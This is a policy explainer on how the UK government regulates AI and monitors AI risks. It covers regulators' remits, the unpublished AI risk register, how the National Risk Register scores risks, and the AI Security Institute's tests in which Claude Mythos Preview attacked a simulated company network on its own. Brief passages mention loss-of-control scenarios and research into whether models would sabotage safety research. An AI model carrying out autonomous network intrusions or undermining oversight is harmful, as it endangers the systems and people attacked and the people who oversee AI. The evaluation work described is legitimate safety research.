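# How the UK government identifies and monitors AI risks, and what foundation models and frontier AI mean for its regulators

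## Who watches for AI risk in the UK, and who regulates it

The United Kingdom has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI). Ministers set policy, and a government team, the Central AI Risk Function (CAIRF), tracks AI risks across departments. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a state research body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests the most capable models but is not a regulator. The bodies with legal powers are mostly older and cover narrower subjects, such as medicines, banking, broadcasting, personal data or competition, and each deals with AI in its own field.

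The arrangement dates from March 2023, about four months after the release of ChatGPT. It has outlasted the Conservative government that designed it, the Starmer government that promised to add binding rules for the biggest developers, and the department that set it out in writing. It is under strain because companies in every sector can now build products on the same very large model, usually one from abroad.

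### A model, its maker and its users

A *foundation model* is a large AI model trained so broadly that people can adapt it to many tasks and build it into many products. For example, an American company might train a language model on a large part of the public internet, and its customers might use that one model to summarise contracts, answer complaints and write software. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, whose abilities and risks people understand least. A model stops being frontier AI when better ones appear, but the products built on it continue to use it.

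The American company is the *developer*. A British software firm pays for access to the model and builds a tool that drafts letters to patients after a hospital visit, and a hospital buys the tool. The software firm and the hospital are both *deployers*, meaning organisations that put a model to use in a product or service. A rule that "the deployer is responsible" therefore doesn't specify which of them is responsible.

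Now the software firm lets the tool open the hospital's booking system and move appointments by itself. This makes the tool an *AI agent*, a system that uses tools to take a series of actions with little human direction. Malcolm (2026), writing for the data protection regulator in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, gives the example of an agent that goes into somebody's contacts to send invitations, although the people listed never agreed to this.

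### The white paper of March 2023

*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, formally set out the government's policy to Parliament. The central decision was to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. In the foreword, Michelle Donelan, then the science secretary, gave the example of a chatbot, which poses different risks when it summarises a long article than when it gives medical advice. A single rule for the chatbot would be too strict for the first use or too lenient for the second, and medical regulators already know the most about the second.

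To keep those regulators roughly consistent, the department gave them five principles. In plain terms:

- Safety, security and robustness: the system works as it should and stands up to faults and attacks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people can find out that AI is in use and, as far as the risk warrants, how it reaches its results.
- Fairness: the system does not discriminate unlawfully or treat people unfairly.
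- Accountability and governance: some identifiable person or organisation answers for it.
- Contestability and redress: someone on the wrong end of a decision can challenge it and get a remedy.

The principles had no statutory force. Donelan worried that early legislation would burden businesses, and the department wanted room to adapt. It did expect to introduce, "when parliamentary time allows", a legal duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles, but kept the option of dropping the idea if the framework worked without it. The duty, which was never introduced, would have bound the regulators and not the companies. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, found in October 2026 that the government still relied on non-legislative approaches, although Labour had promised in its 2024 manifesto to bring in binding rules for the most powerful models.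 The Crime and Policing Act 2026 comes closest to an exception. It includes a power to make regulations on AI safety, mainly about illegal AI-generated content, but ministers had not used it.

The department also knew that its approach would leave gaps between regulators. It described the existing law as a "complex patchwork", and many who responded to an earlier paper had asked for stronger coordination. So it promised to set up central functions inside government, without creating a new AI regulator. Officials would assess and monitor AI risks across the economy, scan for new developments and look for gaps, and check whether the principles were working. They would also support sandboxes (supervised trials in which a firm tests a product alongside regulators), inform businesses and the public, and keep the UK's rules compatible with those of other countries. CAIRF and its register of AI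 risks are part of the risk assessment and monitoring work.

*Artificial intelligence*, an autumn 2023 explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, doubted whether these arrangements would produce a central unit with enough skill and authority to support the regulators. It also noted, as a drawback of the approach, that every regulator has to maintain its own expertise and keep up with increasingly capable models.

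### From the developer to a ward, a bank and a phone

The difficulty is easiest to see by following the American model through Britain.

AISI may have tested the model before release, if the company agreed. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute cannot compel anyone to share a model and depends on the goodwill of the laboratories. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that firms with headquarters in the United States and China develop most of the most advanced models, outside the UK's jurisdiction. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, conceded this in a speech that ITPro covered in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (October 2026), and he called it a question of "democratic power". Two regulators have some hold on developers, though neither is responsible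 for assessing whether the model is safe. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), now also called the Information Commission, enforces data protection law, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can look into deals and conduct that affect British markets.

The software firm is British, so jurisdiction is not an obstacle, but no regulator specifically oversees AI software suppliers. The ICO can act because patient letters contain personal data. Otherwise the firm answers mostly to its customers, under contract. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was not yet law at the start of December 2026, would change this a little. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, it would bring data centres and managed IT providers under cyber security rules and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. That reporting requirement would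 not apply when a tool simply writes a wrong dose into a letter, because no attack has occurred.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices, including software, so whether it regulates a hospital's AI tool depends on what the tool does. A tool that only types up letters is probably not a medical device, but one that suggests a diagnosis probably is. If the tool is a device, the software firm is responsible for it as the manufacturer. *AI In Healthcare* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Gowling WLG, describes checking such a product only once, before sale, as a problem because companies update it often and it performs differently with different data, staff and patients. On 6 October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on the subject, and it has committed itself to stronger checks after sale. If the tool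 runs on a foundation model, the model's developer can also replace that model, which changes the device even though the software firm has changed nothing.

When a bank uses one AI model to answer customers and sort loan applications, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how the bank treats people, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises its soundness. The bank remains responsible if the model goes wrong, even if another company supplied it. Finance is unusual in that its regulators can also oversee suppliers. Once the Treasury designates a supplier as a critical third party, the financial regulators jointly oversee it, but only for the specific services on which the financial system depends. The Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reported five further designations in late 2026.

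The teenager can use the model without going through a software firm, either by downloading the developer's own chatbot or by finding the model inside a social network. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which Parliament wrote mainly for search engines and services where users see each other's posts. The Act fits awkwardly with a chatbot that talks privately to one person. The ICO has powers over the use of her data, and the CMA has powers over the terms she accepted.

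Six regulators now have some authority over products built on this model, but none has a general duty to examine the model itself.

### Why the powers stop at the deployer

UK regulation falls mainly on the organisations that deploy AI rather than those that develop it, largely as the white paper intended. British regulators have powers over activities such as lending money, selling a medical device, handling personal data and running an online service. Deployers do these things in Britain, under their own names and often with a licence that a regulator can take away, while developers sell access to a general tool, frequently from another country. A hospital or bank usually uses the model only through an interface, and cannot see what went into its training or what the developer changed last week. A regulator that orders a deployer to explain itself will therefore get only what the deployer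 knows, which may be little.

There is a good argument for regulating AI without a single central body, because harm happens when AI is used. Rough notes that some people in the field think safety depends on the setting in which an organisation deploys a system as well as on the model's capabilities. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, proposed a single statutory AI body in September 2026. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), lawyers who advise businesses, object in *AI & Human Rights* that such a body could lack the specialist knowledge to judge AI in fields as different as health care and legal services.

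That argument holds for faults that arise from a bad fit between a tool and a ward, but it is much weaker for faults that come with the model. If a certain kind of message makes the model disclose confidential text, it will do so in the hospital, the bank and the phone at the same time. Several regulators then handle separate incidents, and none of them supervises safety at the company that can repair the fault. Officials in the central functions might notice the pattern, but they could not order anybody to act on it.

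An American headquarters does not necessarily put a developer beyond the reach of UK regulators if the company deals with British consumers under its own name. Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the UK in late 2026. According to Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026), the CMA confirmed on 24 November that Meta had amended its consumer terms after discussions, and the ICO confirmed that Meta had agreed to a monitoring and reporting arrangement as the product develops. However, the CMA's result concerned contract terms, and the arrangement with the ICO is voluntary.

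The same article shows how a developer's choices can change a deployer's legal position. An assistant that helps people understand their household spending might start recommending credit products after an update. The FCA looks at what an agent does, so the deployer may then be a credit broker and need authorisation. A business that builds another company's agent into its service therefore needs a say in which new functions go live, which it may not have if the contract gives the developer a general right to update the agent.

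Ministers tabled an amendment to the cyber bill on 19 October 2026 so that government can learn how AI security incidents occur, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as a power over AI companies anywhere in the world. Miller, in *Cyber security*, finds it too weak, because it applies only after an agent has caused an incident through a "loss of oversight or control" and leaves near misses to voluntary reports. Both could be right, since a power can cover companies worldwide but apply in few circumstances. Much will depend on secondary legislation still to come.

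### The plans and the money of 2024

The policy depends on regulators being able to carry it out, so in February 2024 ministers wrote to the main ones to ask how each was applying the white paper. On 1 May the UK government published thirteen replies in *Regulators’ strategic approaches to AI* (2024). They came from the ICO, CMA, FCA, Ofcom, MHRA and Bank of England, and from the regulators of equality, workplace safety, nuclear sites, legal services, energy, schools and exams. Each regulator described its approach to AI's risks and opportunities in its field, its work to build skills, and its plans. Ministers had asked for these accounts but had not issued instructions, so the replies are the regulators' own descriptions of their work. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals in England, is not on the list.

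The government offered £10 million to build regulators' AI capabilities, along with new guidance on the principles and a proposal for a steering committee. Split evenly among the thirteen regulators, the money would be less than £800,000 each. The House of Commons committee that then covered science and technology thought this inadequate. Tech Monitor reported in May 2024 that the committee wanted further support "commensurate to the scale of the task" and had suggested a levy on industry to supplement or replace public money. The sum looks smaller still because, under the policy, many separate regulators are expected to understand the same few models.

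The CMA, FCA, ICO and Ofcom can share that work through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which has no legal powers of its own. In 2024 the government funded a pilot of the forum's AI and Digital Hub, an advice service for firms whose products fall under more than one member. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), the DRCF's joint statement of 30 October, covers how existing law applies to personal AI agents and what the four regulators are doing about them. The regulators expect firms to approach them early, meet the legal requirements before launch, and check again when the product changes. The forum covers the teenager's phone well and the bank in part, but it doesn't cover the ward because the MHRA is not a member.

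### Who holds what since July 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in his first days. *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a Cabinet Office fact sheet of 22 July, lists where its responsibilities went. AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, where they sit alongside a new AI Taskforce and a prime ministerial adviser. Online safety, telecoms and the Government Digital Service moved to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). Science and innovation joined business in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST).

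The fact sheet does not identify who is now responsible for AI regulation policy, and it does not mention CAIRF, which had been a DSIT team. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*, a trade press account, places AI regulation in DBIST. That is plausible because Narayan holds his post jointly in DBIST and the Cabinet Office, but the official text does not confirm it.

Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, observed at the time that opinion on the change was divided. For the first time, AI had a minister who attends cabinet. But Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* quotes the former government adviser Matt Clifford calling the abolition "a big mistake", and reports a warning from Ian Hogarth, the chair of AISI, that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations. That is a serious risk for AISI, which has no legal powers and depends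 mostly on its staff.

Responsibility for AI is split across government. When the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers about personal AI agents on 16 November, it addressed the letter to the Chancellor, the secretaries of state at DCMS and DBIST, and the AI minister. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, DCMS, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre jointly plan the response to incidents with AI agents. The MPs who examined AISI in *Guardrails for growth* sit on the committee for DBIST, while the institute belongs to the Cabinet Office. Burnham's remedy, announced on 30 November, was an AI Cabinet Committee that he would chair. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records the announcement and his request that the AI companies be transparent, which he had no power to require.

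The table gives the position at the start of December 2026.

| Body | Legal power | What it can see of a model |
|---|---|---|
| AISI (Cabinet Office) | None over companies | Whatever a developer agrees to share, before or after release |
| CAIRF | None over companies | No direct view; it works from evidence about risks |
| Ministers (mainly Cabinet Office, DBIST, DCMS) | Can propose bills; can make some AI safety regulations under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 | What AISI, regulators and companies tell them |
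| ICO | Data protection law, over developers and deployers that handle personal data | How personal data enter the training and the product |
| CMA | Competition and consumer law | Terms, marketing and deals, and how a consumer product behaves |
| FCA and Bank of England | Supervision of financial firms; oversight of designated services from critical third parties | A firm's use of the model, and any designated service |
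| MHRA | Medical device law | The manufacturer's evidence about the finished device |
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act 2023, broadcasting and telecoms law | The online service and its safeguards |

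## The government's AI risk register

Each regulator sees the AI risks in its own field, and CAIRF's job is to put them all on one list. DSIT set up CAIRF, a team of policymakers and AI experts, in autumn 2023, and the team has kept an AI Risk Register since that year. There appears to be no published edition. Public information about the register comes from a handful of written answers to MPs and peers and a few lines of guidance for civil servants.

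### From a risk to an owner

The team starts by collecting risks. Lord Vallance, answering for DSIT in December 2024, said that the register listed individual risks to national security, the economy and society. In February 2026 Dan Jarvis, the security minister, also named defence, and said that the register includes scenarios of *loss of control*, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it.

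Officials then assess each risk. No minister has said what scale they use, but the UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), guidance for public bodies that use AI, describes part of the method. Officials write common scenarios and map their causes. For example, if a hospital's letter-drafting tool keeps getting doses wrong, the cause could be poor records at the hospital, careless design at the software firm or the developer's change to the model, and each needs a different remedy.

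Next, CAIRF identifies the relevant risk owners across government, as Saqib Bhatti, then a DSIT minister, told MPs in February 2024. An owner can be a department, an agency or a regulator, according to a later parliamentary answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament. The owner is supposed to prepare for the risk while CAIRF monitors it.

The government has handled other risks this way for years, except in how it assesses them. Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), which covers national emergencies, the department that owns a risk also judges how likely and how harmful it is. For AI, the central team makes its own assessment. That is probably sensible, since few risk owners know much about AI, but it may mean that an owner has to prepare for a risk based on someone else's judgement of how serious it is.

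Giving a risk a single owner works when the risk stays in one field. The MHRA, for example, is the natural owner of the risk that an AI tool misreads scans. But a fault in a foundation model affects every field, and making the MHRA its owner would give the MHRA no new powers over the developer. Bhatti said that DSIT itself would be responsible for measures that cut across departments. DSIT no longer exists, so it is hardest to identify an owner for risks that come from the foundation model itself.

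### The promise to publish

The previous government announced a cross-sector AI risk register on 6 February 2024. Later that month or soon after, an MP asked how many risks were on it. DSIT gave no number, but said the government had committed to publishing the register and that publication "will commence from Spring 2024".

Spring passed, and Labour won the general election in July 2024. When a peer asked in December whether the new government would introduce the register, Vallance replied that it had existed since 2023 and that the government was "considering how best to engage the wider public on our understanding of AI risks". He gave no date. Asked in July 2025 how the government was raising awareness of AI risks, Feryal Clark, another DSIT minister, pointed to the National Security Strategy and an analysis of long-term risks. Jarvis's answer of February 2026 described what the register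 covers but did not mention publication.

The government publishes records of the algorithmic tools that departments use to make significant decisions or deal with the public, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). These records can show that a department uses a particular tool, but they are not a register of risks across the country, and they leave out everything outside the public sector.

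It is unclear who would publish the register now. When GDS, the Government Digital Service, issued the toolkit on 8 September 2026, it still placed CAIRF in DSIT, about seven weeks after the government had announced where DSIT's work would go. The wording is probably a leftover, because an earlier copy had an almost identical sentence. The Cabinet Office is the most likely publisher, as it already runs the national register of emergencies, but no official text confirms this. The Institute for Government warned that moving DSIT's responsibilities would create more uncertainty and a loss of focus, and CAIRF seems to be an example of this.

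### How the National Risk Register scores a risk

The UK Government's better-known list, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), shows what a published AI register might look like. It came out on 14 July and is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. It contains 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios, from floods to attacks on satellites.

The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how officials score risks. They first write a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst plausible version of an event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then estimate how likely it is to happen over the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, or the next two for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. Finally, they judge the harm on seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour,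 security, international order and the environment. Officials base the impact score on the most severe consequences. Panels from industry, universities, charities and local bodies challenge the results.

Both scales run from 1 to 5. GDS also asks departments to score their own AI projects from 1 to 5, but the GDS scores stand for very different probabilities.

| Score | Likelihood, National Risk Register | Impact, National Risk Register | Likelihood, AI Risk Management Toolkit |
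|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor | Under 5% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 5–20% |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 20–50% |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 50–80% |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic | Over 80% |

A pandemic from an unknown germ, for example, scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. Risks are harder to compare than they look on the grid, because the likelihood score covers two years for a cyber attack and five for a flood. If attacks came at a steady rate, a 5–25% chance over two years would be roughly 12–51% over five, so a cyber attack and a flood in the same band are not equally likely.

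### Why AI has no score of its own

AI entered the public register in August 2023. Tech Monitor (2023) reported that the government saw effects "spanning chronic and acute", such as more harmful misinformation or a less competitive economy. An *acute risk* is an event with a start and an end that needs an emergency response, while a *chronic risk* is a long-running pressure that erodes security or welfare. The Cabinet Office left chronic risks out of the scored list that year, to keep it usable for emergency planners, and promised a separate process for them. Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* notes that the register therefore named AI, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance, without an updated assessment. Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that AI was "barely mentioned" and that ministers didn't know what to do about it.

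The separate process took almost two years and led to the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis*, published on 8 July 2025. It covers 26 long-term risks, including "impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence". None has a likelihood band because, according to the full analysis, the risks are so systemic and enduring that assessments based on probability work less well. AI already affects Britain, for example, so it makes little sense to estimate the chance that it will do so within five years. Officials instead gathered evidence on the current situation, ran workshops about possible futures and mapped how each risk could worsen others. In one of their examples, AI-designed ransomware makes attacks more frequent and severe, firms try to hire more cybersecurity staff, and a shortage of skilled people leaves many firms exposed.

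That is a reasonable way to treat a slow pressure, but AI can also cause a sudden emergency, which the 2026 edition covers indirectly. Whenever the government updates the register, the owner of each acute risk must produce evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, affect it. AI can therefore raise the score for a cyber attack without having its own entry. None of the new entries that the guide or the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* describes is about loss of control of AI. When an MP asked in February whether the next edition would include it, Jarvis pointed to the unpublished AI register.

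### Scoring an AI-assisted attack on the police

Attackers could use an AI model to find weaknesses in police systems and write the code for a ransomware attack. The government's classified risk assessment included a cyber attack on the police before the public register did. A document published by UK Parliament lists the risk as R98, "not yet in the public version", and the July 2026 edition of the register made it public. In the scenario, malware spreads across national and local systems until all forces, or a critical number in one region, have to withdraw from them. Investigations collapse, officers lose intelligence they need, and fewer police can respond to emergencies.

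Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that officials gave the risk a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact, the same scores as an attack on data centres. For data centres, the magazine says this impact score means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds. It describes the likelihood as "highly unlikely", but the UK Government's guide labels the same band "High", so the percentage is a better guide than the label.

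The public documents do not explain how officials arrived at 5–25%, but they would need to know how many groups are likely to try and how likely each is to succeed. As an example with invented numbers, suppose ten capable groups try in two years and each has a 1% chance of causing the worst case. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, which is in band 4. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and each group's chance of success, the result is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, in band 5. If AI instead helps defenders more than attackers and halves each group's chance, the result is just under 5%, in band 3. Modest changes in the assumptions about AI can therefore move the risk between bands 3, 4 and 5.

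There is mostly no *base rate* here, meaning a measure of how often something has happened in comparable past cases. A rough one exists for the number of attempts. The Cabinet Office's *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government* records that the nationally significant incidents handled by the National Cyber Security Centre more than doubled in 2025. But that count covers every kind of target and does not separate out the attacks in which AI made a difference. Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats* reports that Narayan, the AI minister, said in October 2026 that a breach of Britain's cyber defences was "likely, if not inevitable". He meant any breach, whereas the register's scenario is a national or regional collapse of police systems.

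There is no base rate for the chance that an attempt succeeds, because no attack has yet taken down police systems across the UK. There is also no record of how much a given model adds to an attacker's chance. AISI's tests provide useful evidence of what models can do in a simulated network, but a real attacker would face a defended police system and could be caught. The models also change within the two-year window. The length of software task that leading models could complete about half the time had grown from minutes to about 12 hours by February 2026, so a likelihood based on one summer's models may be out of date by the next.

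Impact is easier to estimate than likelihood, since a computer failure does similar damage whatever caused it. Officials drew lessons for the new risk of "digital resilience failure" from the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty software update stopped computers around the world. Even so, Infosecurity Magazine reports that they put its likelihood anywhere from 1% to over 25%, and its impact anywhere from moderate to catastrophic. Ranges this wide make it hard to rank one risk above another.

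When there are no base rates, risk assessors usually ask experts instead. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey covering 24 kinds of AI risk, experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if present trends continue. Weapons and cyber attacks stayed above 10% even when the experts assumed practical safeguards. On the national register's scales, those 18 risks would rank alongside a pandemic. The result deserves some caution, because the survey counted a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, as well as a million deaths, and because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check the experts' judgement against. It does suggest that leaving AI without a score is a choice about method, and that the missing score tells planners little about how large the risk is.

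Counting AI only inside other risks has another drawback. If the score for an attack on the police goes up in the next edition, readers will not be able to tell whether the models got better or the police computers got older. Ministers would need to know, because they could respond to better models with rules for developers and to older computers with money for the police.

### Futures without odds

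Much of the government's other work on emerging AI risk gives no probabilities, in some cases deliberately. In 2023, the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, developed scenarios for 2030 with more than 70 experts. The Office chose five uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and who would have access to it, and gave each two extreme outcomes, making 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, and the experts voted to narrow the remaining 13 to five. A UK Government paper on frontier AI presented five scenarios in 2023. It also said, in a point that still matters for regulators, that a model can be dangerous without matching people at everything, because the danger depends on particular abilities and on how people use them.

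A companion paper, the UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, looked only two years ahead. It judged the aggregate risk "significant" and said that regulation around the world was incomplete and highly likely to be failing to anticipate future developments.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, updates the five futures:

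- Slow Burn: progress slows, few organisations adopt AI, and security measures contain most harms.
- Open Frontier: progress slows, but many people can get capable models, and security measures struggle.
- Augmented Growth: progress continues, people stay involved in most tasks, and the economy booms.
- Transformation Economy: progress continues, AI displaces many workers, and most of the profits go abroad.
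- Take-Off: AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental work, and developers neglect safety as they race.

The Office did not estimate how likely its scenarios are, so officials cannot use them to decide whether loss of control deserves more money than fraud, a decision that a risk register is supposed to support. The scenarios assume no action by the UK government, so that officials can test a policy in each one and see where it fails. The Office warns that without government intervention, AI could cause serious and "potentially even existential" harms, and that great damage would be possible even if capabilities improved little further.

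The treatment of jobs shows how the method has changed. In 2023 the Office treated job losses as part of how widely organisations adopt AI. In 2026 it made them a separate uncertainty, because firms can adopt AI quickly and either keep their staff or replace them. It found that AI could displace a significant number of workers by 2030 and could improve the pay and prospects of others, and that routine work will probably become more automated even if unemployment stays low. Anyone monitoring the labour market would therefore need to track adoption and employment separately. Gradual job loss is a chronic risk that may never lead the government to declare an emergency, so it is unlikely to appear on the scored list.

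The government also draws on outside scientists through the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on general-purpose AI that it commissioned. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the review, and a secretariat inside AISI supports it. The first full edition drew on 100 experts and a panel with members from 30 countries and several international bodies (UK Government, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025). The *International AI safety report* (2025) concluded that a wide range of futures was possible and that much would depend on how societies and governments act. By the 2026 edition, the experts thought that frontier models were improving faster than regulators and risk managers could adapt, according to Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities*.

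IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists the practices that the 2026 edition recommends combining: threat modelling (working out who could cause harm and how), capability evaluations (tests under set conditions of what a model can do, including harmful tasks) and incident reporting. Incident reporting matters most for CAIRF, because it would in time supply the base rates that the police example lacks. However, the review is global and does not rank risks for Britain or assign them to British owners.

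### The logs that departments keep

The toolkit of September 2026 is the most practical of these instruments. A project team goes through nine categories of risk, including cost, legal compliance, security and harm to people. It scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores. GDS encourages each department to keep a central log of the AI risks in its projects and to share it with GDS and CAIRF, so that these two bodies can see where work on causes and remedies would help most.

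GDS acknowledges "a lack of historical data" on which to base the likelihoods. It suggests that teams combine any existing records with model tests, expert judgement and user trials. This approach is more promising for a single tool than for national risks, because a department can run its letter-drafting tool on a thousand old cases and count the errors, but nobody can run repeated trials of a national emergency.

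The scores will be hard to add up because the bands differ from the national ones and departments may weight their scores by how much risk they are willing to accept. Equal scores from two departments therefore need not mean equal risks. Multiplying likelihood by impact can also give unlikely catastrophes low scores. A 4% chance of a catastrophe scores 1 × 5 = 5, the same as a near-certain but trivial failure, while a 60% chance of a moderate failure scores 4 × 3 = 12. The National Risk Register plots likelihood and impact separately on a grid, so a national power cut still shows up as an unlikely catastrophe. If CAIRF sorted the departments' logs by total score, it would push such risks down the list.

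Sharing the logs is voluntary, and they cover only the government's own use of AI. They will not record a criminal's use of a downloaded model or a bank's use of a chatbot. They could still help reveal faults in foundation models. If six departments run tools on the same model and all record the same fault, CAIRF is well placed to notice that the fault lies in the model.

### What publication would cost

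No minister argued in the answers quoted here that the AI register has to stay secret, but there is a case for secrecy. The register covers defence and national security, and an entry that explained which model abilities worry officials, and which public services could not cope, would help an attacker. Owners might describe their weaknesses less frankly if the public could read the result. Developers let AISI test their models voluntarily, and some might share less if findings appeared in a public list. People might also read uncertain scores as forecasts. The Cabinet Office already has to explain that the National Risk Register is a planning tool, not a prediction.

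The government has dealt with all of these objections elsewhere. In the UK Government's 2023 register, Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, wrote that officials had left information out only for a specific reason, such as national security or commercial confidentiality. The 2026 guide describes the approach as "transparent by default" but says some highly sensitive matters are left out. The risk of an attack on the police moved from the classified assessment to the public one without any apparent harm. A public assessment can also cover a single field. The UK Health Security Agency's first public report on health threats, *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2025), drew on the techniques of the classified assessment.

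A bare list of AI risks would reveal little that isn't already public. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) describes a public database of more than 1,600 risks taken from 65 earlier frameworks. Only the government knows which of these it considers serious for Britain and who has agreed to deal with each. Hospitals, banks and councils would benefit most from knowing this, since they run the systems that would fail, and outside experts could point out what officials had missed.

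Publishing the register would also let others check CAIRF's work. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, supported a central risk team in its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023) and recommended that the government model it on the "three lines of defence". In that scheme, common in large companies, the people who run an activity manage its risks, a separate team oversees them, and independent auditors check both. Departments and regulators are the first line here and CAIRF is the second. Ministers have not said who the third is, and Parliament can hardly fill the role because it cannot see the register.

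The strongest reasons for secrecy apply to particular entries, which officials could withhold or shorten. For each remaining risk, they could publish the title, the owner and the date of the last review. This would let MPs see which risks have had no owner since DSIT closed, while revealing almost nothing to an attacker. Publishing the number of risks, which an MP asked for in 2024 and did not get, would be safer still.

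## The AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos

Officials who want to score the risk of an AI-assisted attack on the police need to know how much a model adds to an attacker's chances. AISI comes closest to measuring that. In April and May 2026 it published tests in which Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, attacked a simulated company network without human help. The first version completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it.

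Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the company thought Mythos dangerous enough to launch an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics replied that Anthropic was exaggerating. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model look powerful, so an outside test was useful, even though AISI could run the model only with Anthropic's agreement.

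### How AISI grew, and what it tests

The government created AISI in 2023, at first as a taskforce on foundation models with £100 million of initial funding. In February 2024, AISI reported that it had hired 23 researchers since October and begun *pre-deployment testing*, where an outside body evaluates a model before its release. By May it had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco. When the institute changed its name in 2025, ministers said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyber attacks and weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

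AISI's teams study cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, how well developers' safeguards hold up, whether models would sabotage safety research, and how far chatbots can change people's minds. The broadest summary of this work is the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, which draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. AISI had not announced a second edition by late November 2026, so newer figures come from its separate evaluations.

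AISI first tested people with a doctorate or equivalent professional experience on chemistry and biology questions. They scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. Models have since far exceeded the expert score in biology and are catching up fast in chemistry. AISI says knowledge alone does not make a model as useful in a laboratory as a trained researcher, so it also tests whether models can write experimental protocols and work out why an experiment failed. Models have made considerable progress on those skills too. In cyber security, the report found improvement at every level of difficulty, and AISI has published most of its newer numbers in that field.

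### An attack in 32 steps

AISI began in 2023 by asking chatbots questions. It then moved to *capture-the-flag* tasks, in which the player exploits a weakness in a small system to retrieve hidden text. These have four levels of difficulty, from tasks that a data analyst with little security knowledge might complete to expert-level tasks, which usually require more than ten years' experience. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded on these tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. However, only eight of the 70 tasks that AISI uses for comparisons over time are at expert level.

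Puzzles of this kind test one skill at a time. Ghanem (2025), a researcher at the institute, said in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these puzzles are not very realistic or complex and poorly represent the monitoring that defenders do. AISI therefore builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks where an attack takes many connected steps.

The range that made Mythos famous is called The Last Ones. It imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from a first look around to control of the whole network. The model starts with access to the network, so the test does not measure how an attacker would get in. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Each attempt by the model was limited to 100 million *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

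On average, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model and the next best in the test, averaged 16. Most of Mythos Preview's lead came from the three runs that completed all 32 steps. The other seven must have averaged about 18.

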